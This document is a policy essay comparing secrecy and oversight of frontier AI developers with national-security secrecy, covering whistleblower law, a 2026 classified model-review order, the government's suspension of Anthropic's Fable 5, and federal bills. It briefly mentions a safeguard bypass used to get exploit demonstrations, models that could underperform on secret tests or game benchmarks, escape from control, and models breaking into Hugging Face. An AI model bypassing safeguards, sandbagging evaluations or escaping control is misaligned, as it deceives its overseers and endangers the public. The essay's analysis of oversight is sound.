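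Even when a company publishes a promise, outsiders can't easily check whether it is kept. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to the objections and alleged discrimination against a male colleague, which the executive denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the internal records.

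### How intelligence staff report

Under a 1998 law, American intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The term includes a serious or flagrant problem in a classified activity, even if no law has been broken, but excludes differences of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If so, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or fails to pass it on accurately, the employee can approach the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on protecting the secrets.

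Agencies may not revoke a clearance or otherwise punish staff for making a protected report. But the main federal whistleblower statute excludes the intelligence agencies, so their employees who face reprisals generally have to rely on inspectors general instead of the courts.

Political leaders can also obstruct the process. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it in late September, after weeks of public pressure. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

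An intelligence employee who gives classified information to the press risks prison, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence under the Espionage Act. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, to 63 months for sending a news site one classified report about Russian hacking of American election systems.

An intelligence employee is usually in a better position than an AI engineer to warn confidentially about a danger that breaks no law. The law for intelligence employees names the people who may receive the secret, sets deadlines for those recipients and does not require a suspected crime. Among AI workers, members of a company's risk team in California have the most similar reporting channel, though an attorney general's office has less experience judging AI research than an intelligence committee has judging intelligence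 work.

AI employees who go public are less likely to be prosecuted than people who leak state secrets. To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors must prove that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which is seldom true of a public warning. Employees are more likely to be sued or lose their jobs, and they may also lose valuable equity. In 2024, publicity did more than any court to free OpenAI's former staff from their exit agreements.

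### The fear of theft

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, which contains such protections. The worry has some basis, because an employee could copy valuable files, offer them to a competitor and, once caught, claim to have been gathering evidence of danger. A standard based on reasonable belief may make that claim harder to disprove, and an agency that receives the files could lose them to hackers. OpenAI's announcement of its revised policy (2026) also cites national security as a reason to keep former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

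These risks justify limits on what an employee may take and who may receive it, but they do not justify leaving the engineer unprotected, because a warning to an official about a dangerous training run rarely needs to include the model's weights or code. The proposed federal law would even protect employees who report that a model is easy to steal. The companies' argument is stronger against the letter's request that employees be free to publish confidential information after other channels fail, since the employee would decide whether those channels had failed and how much to reveal. The argument does not support the exit agreements of 2024, because OpenAI could protect its secrets without making former staff promise not to criticise it. It released most of them from that promise and kept its confidentiality agreements in force.

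## The US government's confidential review of frontier models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which officials can test advanced models themselves before release, rather than relying only on one employee's account of a dangerous model. The government classifies its tests and keeps the companies' information confidential, so the public can't check the government's judgement or the evidence behind it.

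According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He signed the narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and Homeland Security in charge of the review. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. The three departments had 60 days to design the review, in consultation with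 White House officials and the Department of Commerce.

The departments had to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The order itself sets no threshold. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out models' ability to help with biological weapons and the acceleration of AI research that METR studied at Anthropic.

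The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive the model. If partners are due to get it on 1 September and the public on 1 October, officials could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public. The developer could also offer much less time.

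The order requires "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and the use of the material the government receives, but leaves the details to the framework. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for classified information and confidential business information would probably keep most of the material from the public. A written promise of secrecy would also help a developer claim compensation if officials later published its trade secrets, as the 1972 guarantee did for Monsanto. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that attackers will target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models.

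Officials can't normally classify a company's own research, but they can classify the results of the government's own tests. The law might then forbid a developer to publish what the government found out about its own model. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't give developers a right to see the results for their own models.

The order's section on model review does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and creates no rights enforceable in court. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme could miss important models if developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly or the review was too short to find the risks.

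The framework was due on 1 August. Four days later, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026, Tech Policy Press) said that the White House intended to keep it secret. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

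Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory power against a developer. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models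 off for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

The official reason was national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method. Anthropic complied but argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

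Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) gives a fuller account. The government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with older and rival models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the demonstration.

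The directive's dates, scope and withdrawal are well documented. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. The account of what prompted the directive comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in presenting the flaw as minor, as does the claim that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Officials may have had other evidence that they did not share. The public can't compare the two sides' evidence, because Anthropic's account includes neither the government's full reasons nor the complete Amazon report.

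A restriction by nationality is also an odd response to a flaw in a model's safeguards, because an American criminal could exploit the flaw as easily as a foreign one. Officials may have worried mainly about foreign governments. They may also have used export controls because they were the quickest power available, even though export law regulates who receives a technology, not whether a product is safe.

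On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Journalists put the length of the episode at two weeks, 18 days or 19 days, depending partly on whether they counted to the letter lifting the controls or to the return of service.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but that also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presented these promises as an extension of its earlier cooperation, not as a condition for lifting the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s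 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

The episode makes it harder to judge how voluntary the review is. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI did so for about two weeks. De Mooy argues that the review has so far relied on government pressure, and that companies have probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. No law required OpenAI to submit to the review, but it had just seen the government force a rival's newest products off the market.

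### Who could check the decision

Anthropic could check one part of the government's case because it had both the model and a copy of the report. No outside critic could have run the same comparison so quickly. But the company could not put its findings into effect by itself and had to comply while it argued.

The export rules allow a company to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who oversees the bureau. That official works for the secretary who signed the June letter, so the appeal is not independent.

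Courts could do more, within limits. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the bureau normally acts, exempts its decisions from the general statute that lets companies ask a judge whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still argue that the government exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The law authorizing the order barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before losing its property.

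A developer could use *Ralls* to demand more than a letter without details, but it would not get classified evidence. The government might also use the state secrets privilege to keep some material out of the case altogether. The larger difficulty is time, since *Ralls* took almost two years to reach that ruling and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A judge can suspend an order within days, but rarely does when the government cites national security and the judge has not seen its evidence.

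Congress has an unusually strong right to information about export controls. Under the 2018 act, the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request information the government obtained under the export rules, including companies' confidential submissions. Neither needs the committee vote that a subpoena may require. The full committee can disclose confidential material only if it decides that keeping it secret would be against the national interest. The right to request information may not cover intelligence that officials relied on but obtained in other ways.

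The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine whether the bureau followed its own procedures, but could not reverse the decision. Inspectors general have less freedom to examine the review conducted under Trump's order, because the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, whose departments run it, can each halt an investigation on national security grounds. The CIA director can do the same.

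### Five questions about the framework

De Mooy accepts that governments have good reason to examine powerful models before release, as they have long done with other technologies that have civilian and military uses. Her article proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the framework:

1. **What makes a model covered?** Officials should publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA director decides. A developer should be able to predict the outcome before training ends.
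2. **How long can a review last?** There should be a fixed limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.
3. **Who gets early access, and by what criteria?** About 100 organisations had access by August, but the government had not published how it chose them. Smaller companies and independent researchers may never have a chance to apply.
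4. **What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?** It should receive written reasons, with only narrow redactions for national security, and be able to appeal to a different authority.
5. **What will the public learn, and when?** At a minimum, the government should publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, and announce promptly when a review leads to a restriction.

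De Mooy would add a consequence for officials who fail to report, such as a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress. If the failures continued, the government's authority to run the review would expire unless Congress renewed it.

None of this requires the government to publish its tests, and there are strong reasons to classify the questions and the detailed results. A developer that knew the questions in advance could train its model to do badly on them, or adjust its safeguards to stop only those examples. The questions may also reveal unrepaired weaknesses in real computer systems, or how much the NSA knows about attacking them.

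The case for hiding the threshold is weaker but not negligible. Companies often design products to fit just inside a published limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China using published performance limits, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers modified chips that fell below them. The Commerce Department had to rewrite the rules a year later. Foreign intelligence services could also use a published capability threshold to identify the models most worth stealing.

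De Mooy answers that export rules have worked with public thresholds for decades. Companies could look up what encryption strength or processor speed required a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A threshold for a model's ability to hack is harder to set because that ability, unlike the length of an encryption key, has no agreed unit. A developer would learn very little from a threshold such as "scores above 60 per cent on the classified test". De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, but concedes that computing power alone is a poor measure of danger, because later training can make a model more capable without taking it over the threshold.

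A reasonable compromise would be to publish the screening criteria but keep the tests secret. Developers would then know when to expect a review without learning how to pass it. Keeping the tests secret doesn't justify hiding how long reviews take, how often they end in restrictions or how a company can appeal.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals from 2026 would replace some of this discretion with a statute. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the draft would impose reporting duties on frontier developers, require outside audits, protect whistleblowers and set civil penalties. It would also override some state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best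 federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping limits on state laws.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. It turns one part of the larger draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains detailed rules for stopping a model, so it is the best version of the sponsors' plan to compare with the government's actions in June.

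Anthropic wrote the third proposal and circulated it privately to a small number of congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October.

| | Government action in 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sees the evidence** | An NSA-led group, under a voluntary framework; developers "as appropriate" | Licensed evaluators; a new Under Secretary of Commerce and the attorney general can obtain unredacted reports | Evaluators that register with Commerce and must report an imminent risk to it within 72 hours |
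| **Who can stop a model** | Commerce, in June, through export controls | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| **Who reviews the stop** | The Commerce Department on appeal; courts on limited grounds | A Commerce hearing, then a federal court in Washington once the order is final | The court, before the stop takes effect |
| **Status** | Order signed 2 June; controls lifted 30 June | Introduced 23 July; in committee in September | Discussion draft; Anthropic promised in October to rewrite part of it |

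#### Who sees the evidence

The state laws give officials no right to read the redacted parts of a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would close much of this gap. A developer that redacted its published framework would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed evaluator, who would have access to unredacted records and staff.

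The evaluator would report at least every six months and send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit them first. If officials thought the public version hid too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions. That resembles the procedure Hattingh had proposed for the states. The public still could not obtain the full reports, because the bill exempts them from freedom-of-information requests.

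Anthropic's draft would allow developers to pay their evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would also work for the companies they assess, but they would need a licence, which they could lose for weak methods or a lack of independence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the October draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Bullock warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

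#### Who can stop a model, and who reviews the stop

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk much as the state laws do. The process would have several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the Secretary can skip the notice but must explain why in writing.
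2. Within three days, the Secretary sends the order and its basis to four congressional committees, with a classified annex if necessary.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The developer gets all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order on new findings.
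5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with justified redactions. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Had these rules applied in June, Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic and Congress why it had acted. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Commerce would also have struggled to show that the flaw could lead to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. But a judge might not have heard Anthropic's case, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and an 18-day restriction could end before the hearing produced a decision.

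The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The rule has a gap because it depends on the government's reason for acting. A future administration could impose export controls and cite a smaller security threat. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the government's real concern was catastrophic risk.

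Anthropic's draft gives developers more protection. To suspend a model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court that a catastrophe of similar size was foreseeable and imminent, and that it would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Under this draft, Fable 5 would probably have stayed available in June while the government made its case. That would have spared customers a needless shutdown if the government was wrong about the danger, but given attackers more time to use the model if it was right.

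According to Hashim, the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Prior review by a judge gives a company the strongest protection against a mistaken or political decision. It also suits a company that had just lost access to its own newest products. But it requires the government to have evidence good enough to present in court. The developer holds most of that evidence, so weak evaluators would make the government's case harder to prove.

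In June, Anthropic's policy framework had called for governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the October draft put those ideas into legislative language but did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Anthropic admitted that the wording that would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting was "not precise enough", and has promised to revise it.

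The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules in those areas, including most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In return, federal officials would see more than those states' officials do. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and parts of it also went to the Science Committee. Like the whistleblower bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

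## Where the comparison with national security holds and where it breaks

Outsiders face the same obstacles when they try to check an intelligence agency or an AI developer. Decisions rest on information they can't read. The organisation keeps the records, so outsiders have to guess what exists. The Senate committee learned of the CIA's interrogation tapes only two years after officers had destroyed them. Some disclosures would also do harm. A list of informants could get them killed, and instructions for making a virus more contagious could help someone start an epidemic.

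A review of the political theorist Rahul Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) in the Claremont Review of Books described a Catch-22 in which nobody can identify an abuse of secrecy without access to the secret. *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, argues that a government can use secrecy to hide unlawful acts, poor or controversial judgements, and incompetent analysis, and to avoid defending its decisions in public. A company can use secrecy in the same ways. Weak analysis can also be an honest mistake. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a badly framed staff survey for a conclusion that METR accepted on other grounds.

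### What a secret protects

Governments justify state secrets by the harm that disclosure would do to the country. Whether an AI developer can use the same justification depends on what its secret protects.

| What the secret protects | Example | Does the national-security argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A route to a biological weapon | Yes, whoever holds it |
| A market position | A training method that makes a chatbot cheaper to build | No |
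| Both | Model weights, or a method that speeds up AI research | Only as far as disclosure would harm people other than the owner |

Some secrets that protect the public need to last only a short time. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes how computer-security researchers came to distrust protecting a system by hiding how it works. Hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and an attacker may still find it. Researchers usually use coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after allowing time for a repair. A developer could treat a flaw in its model's safeguards the same way. A weapon recipe is different because there may be no repair to wait for.

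In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold extends the national-security argument to training methods. He compares advanced AI labs to private nuclear facilities and warns that China could gain military superiority by stealing their work. Transparency rules can't stop spies, so he would classify the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and require their developers' staff to hold clearances. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the government has a critical security interest both in protecting the labs' trade secrets and in monitoring what they build, and that it can pursue both (testimony on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

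These arguments support keeping a method from foreign spies, and perhaps from the public, but not from a vetted official who will never build a competing model. One way to examine a secret kept for mixed reasons is therefore to look at whom the company refuses to tell.

Stretching the word "security" is also dangerous. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, describes how governments have extended security arguments for secrecy to migration, energy, health and finance. A 1989 British law made protecting the nation's "economic well-being" part of the Security Service's job. If every commercially valuable method counted as a security secret, a developer could use the argument to hide almost anything. The American classification order partly guards against this by forbidding officials to classify information in order to restrain competition.

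### Making the policy of secrecy public

Citizens can't openly evaluate some policies without defeating them. The political scientist Dennis Thompson set out this dilemma in his 1999 article "Democratic Secrecy" (quoted in Chinen 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*). His answer was a test that *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (Mokrosinska 2018) describes as "second order publicity about first order secrecy". A government may keep a particular fact secret if the public knows about the policy that allows this and can argue about it.

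The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* discusses the example of a police operation against a local mafia. If the police announced the date, the suspects would hide and the operation would fail, but the need for secrecy does not make the operation unjust. The police can still tell the public that they carry out surprise raids, who authorises them and what happens to officers who abuse the power.

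American classification passes Thompson's test fairly well, because the rules on who may classify information, on what grounds and for how long are public. METR's arrangement with Anthropic also does reasonably well, because readers know that the company could redact the report, what reason it gave, and which important evidence METR could not discuss. OpenAI's old exit agreement failed because former employees who signed it could not admit that it existed. The federal review of frontier models passes only in part. President Trump's order is public, but the White House reportedly intended to keep secret the framework that implements it.

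However, a developer that publishes its secrecy policy gives people notice of what it withholds, but no chance to consent. Mokrosinska argues in her later article that a government's need for secrecy is not enough to make it democratically legitimate. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) argues that the public can give a kind of consent in advance by expressly authorising officials to keep certain secrets and reviewing their conduct afterwards. Voters can do this through the people they elect. Legislatures have authorised trade secrecy too, but mainly to protect businesses from theft, not to settle what people should know about catastrophic risks.

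### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

Thompson's test fails completely when outsiders don't know that a secret exists. Pozen calls such a secret "deep". A "shallow" secret is one where people know that someone is withholding information but not what it contains. He took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied it to private disputes. For example, what a boss says in a closed meeting about an employee's work is a shallow secret if she knows the meeting took place and a deep one if she doesn't.

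Pozen treats the depth of a government secret as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. Suppose the CIA plans to assassinate a foreign prime minister and tells only a few people in the White House. If it also tells a handful of Justice Department lawyers, the public still knows nothing, but the secret becomes shallower. The lawyers' job is to enforce the law, so they are likely to object.

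The same measures apply to a developer's secrets. The evidence Anthropic blacked out in METR's November report was a shallow secret, and a parliamentary committee was asking for it within weeks. Anthropic's private estimate that its research speed-up might exceed a factor of two was much deeper, because nobody outside could ask about it until METR revealed that it existed. Telling an evaluator about an unreleased model also makes that secret shallower, even if the evaluator can't publish anything.

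Pozen's main objection to deep secrets is that their keepers never have to give reasons for them, because nobody else knows there is anything to ask about. He also rejects the idea that a government owns its information as a private citizen might, because officials act in the public's name. That second argument does not apply to companies, whose secrets are property under American law. But Scheppele considered deep secrets presumptively unjust even between private parties, because they leave the other side unable to protect itself. People whom an unannounced AI model could endanger are likewise unable to protect themselves.

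A developer could answer that merely admitting a capability exists can help rivals. This is a fair reason to delay announcing it publicly, but a weaker reason to hide it from officials.

### Elections, shareholders and self-interest

The director of the CIA answers to an elected president and to congressional committees that influence the agency's budget, while an AI developer's chief executive answers to a board that shareholders elect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

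Elected overseers often do their job badly, which makes this difference look smaller in practice. In *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book in the CIA's own journal, Manosevitz agrees with Sagar that Congress can't oversee intelligence proactively while it relies on the executive branch for information. It does better once a leak shows it where to look, as the Senate did with the interrogation programme. Deeks adds that committees often lack strong incentives and sometimes lack experience, and that judges defer to the government because they doubt their own competence.

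Companies are subject to general laws that national security agencies can often avoid. Investors can sue a company over misleading statements, and the company can't invoke the state secrets privilege. California sued OpenAI four months after the company's models broke into Hugging Face, whereas no CIA official has been prosecuted for the abuses in the agency's interrogation programme.

Elected officials have a reason to care about people who own no shares, although elections don't guarantee good oversight and a company without elected overseers is still subject to the law. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so if a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, other people bear most of the loss. Chinen observes that secrecy lets a government pass the consequences of inaccurate information on to its citizens without answering for them. A company that hides a serious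 risk can do the same to people who have never dealt with the company.

Government agencies don't earn money from their secrets as developers do, but they have budgets and reputations to protect. In 1994 Congress created a commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its unanimous report, *Secrecy* (1997), called secrecy a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. It warned that too much secrecy leaves policymakers ill-informed and the government unaccountable. In testimony on the Federation of American Scientists website, Moynihan attributed excessive secrecy to the way organisations behave, starting with the sociologist Max Weber's argument that bureaucracies guard their knowledge to increase their power.

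Too much classification also makes real secrets less safe. The report's first chapter, hosted by FAS, cites a complaint from more than forty years earlier that the system was too overloaded to protect the information that needed it. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the commission proposed declassifying information after 10 years unless an agency recertified the need for secrecy, and after 30 years unless disclosure would cause demonstrable harm. The commission's first recommendation was that Congress pass a law governing classification. About twenty years later, a witness told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out, according to testimony on Unredacted's website. Pozen writes that agencies reported a record 23.4 million classification decisions in fiscal year 2008.

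Companies and agencies can both keep secrets out of self-interest, but the law treats that motive differently in each case. An official who classifies a document to protect an agency's reputation breaks the rules, while a company that withholds a method to stay ahead of its rivals is using trade secret law as legislators intended. Proof of a selfish motive can therefore discredit a classification decision but not a trade secret claim.

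### Who approves a secret and who may read it

An official has to record a reason for classifying something, and other officials can overrule the decision, but no one has to approve a trade secret. *Secrets and Leaks* (Aftergood, 2014), another review of Sagar's book, provides evidence that official review makes a difference. Between 1996 and 2012, the government's classification appeals panel completely overturned the agency's decision in 27 per cent of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned it in another 41 per cent.

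Sagar doubts that officials who review classification have any incentive to promote transparency. The panel's record is evidence against this, but it doesn't show that most classification is wrong, because people are more likely to appeal decisions that look weak and the panel reviews only a tiny fraction of all decisions. People also can't appeal the classification of a document they have never heard of, so the panel rarely reviews deep secrets. Still, it corrects some errors and records how often it finds them. No such record exists for the redactions in American safety frameworks, because no official routinely reviews them.

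Members of the Senate intelligence committee may read every paper the committee receives, while METR read what Anthropic agreed to show it. This difference in access is less sharp than it sounds, because the CIA withdrew documents from the Senate's investigators, and British ministers can veto disclosure to Parliament's intelligence committee. Sagar even defends some withholding, arguing that a president may need to hide a delicate diplomatic manoeuvre from an indiscreet committee member.

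An independent judge or panel of experts might settle such disputes. In a short article about his book, *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"* (2013), Sagar gives three reasons to doubt that this would work:

- The arbiter would lack the political knowledge to tell whether the president was hiding wrongdoing or protecting a legitimate plan.
- No objective scale exists for weighing public participation against security, so the result would depend on the arbiter's values.
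- Political forces would try to capture the office, and citizens could not detect this if the arbiter worked in secret.

He points to the court that secretly approved surveillance by the National Security Agency. When Edward Snowden revealed the programmes in 2013, critics questioned the court as well as the agency.

Similar doubts apply to private evaluators, though some are more serious than others. To judge whether a redaction is commercially necessary, an evaluator has to know what rivals already know. METR can judge this better than most because it has examined internal evidence from four developers, but its promises of confidentiality limit what it can say. Even with that knowledge, the choice between informing the public and protecting a company's lead depends on values. Capture is the most serious problem. A company can refuse to work again with an evaluator whose findings it dislikes,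 and readers who see only the conclusions can't tell whether the evaluator softened them to avoid that.

Leakers may expose hidden wrongdoing when overseers fail to, and Sagar considers them the main way people learn of it. He calls this "bitter medicine". Leakers are neither elected nor appointed, and the public can't be sure which disclosures to trust. In Aftergood's summary, Sagar would consider a leak justified if it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, poses no disproportionate threat to public safety, goes no further than necessary and comes from a named person. He would allow anonymity if the wrongdoing is gross.

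The leak of OpenAI's exit agreements meets several of these conditions. The documents were strong evidence, and publishing contract terms endangered nobody. But the leak fails the first condition, abuse of public authority, because OpenAI held none. For companies, that condition would have to become something like "reveals a serious danger to the public". An employee who fears what a future model might do would then usually struggle to meet the second condition, because a forecast is rarely clear and convincing evidence.

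### Rivals as a source of evidence

Several developers build similar models, so outsiders can compare them. Anthropic made such a comparison with rival models to dispute the government's reasons for suspending Fable 5. Intelligence agencies also have counterparts abroad, and Deeks notes that American allies sometimes challenge American intelligence and ask for better evidence. But they usually do so in private, so the public rarely gets a second account to compare with the first.

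Competition also discourages disclosure. If two developers each have a safety test that the other lacks, both would be safer with both tests, but a developer that publishes alone gives up its advantage and gets nothing in return. Rivals' safety results can also mislead when they agree. If every developer relies on the same benchmarks and models learn to do well on them without becoming safer, good results from several developers are little more reassuring than good results from one.

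Companies can check governments as well as each other. Deeks (2020), in *Can Tech Companies and Local Governments Mitigate Abuses of Government Secrecy?*, calls them "secrecy surrogates" for the public. They operate the systems that foreign hackers attack, and sometimes know more than the government does. In 2010 Google was the first to identify major Chinese intrusions into a range of American companies. Officials also share classified warnings with technology companies and reportedly ask them to include American intelligence in their own public reports. A company wants its reports to be accurate, so it has a reason to question weak evidence, and unlike a leaker, it can do so without revealing the secret.

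Deeks concedes that companies are "only a partial fix". They may fear losing access to intelligence, and their influence lasts only as long as the government needs their cooperation. The Fable 5 episode adds another limit. Anthropic had the expertise to test the government's case, as Deeks would expect, but it had no cooperation to withhold because it was the target of the order rather than a partner, and it also had a product to sell. A company's challenge to the government is useful evidence, but outsiders still need a way to check it.

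### Who can leave

AI companies have a reason to behave well that intelligence agencies lack, because customers can switch to another chatbot, engineers can resign and investors can sell. A citizen who dislikes an intelligence agency would have to emigrate. This difference is a common argument for leaving companies more freedom.

The argument works best for faults customers notice, such as high prices or poor answers. A customer with a useful model doesn't experience the risk that the next one will help someone build a weapon, and can't react to that risk if the company keeps it secret. Staff know more, but until May 2024 those who left OpenAI and then criticised it could lose equity they had already earned. When worried employees leave, the company also loses the people most likely to object from inside.

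People who aren't a developer's customers can't escape its risks by taking their business elsewhere. An AI-assisted cyberattack could stop a hospital patient's treatment even if the patient has never used the developer's products. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* argues that technologies from which people "cannot meaningfully opt out" may need public mechanisms of trust even when customers don't demand them. Bystanders have less power over a developer than citizens have over their own government, because they can't move out of reach of an epidemic the company might cause and have no vote on who runs the company.

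### Public evidence or private checks

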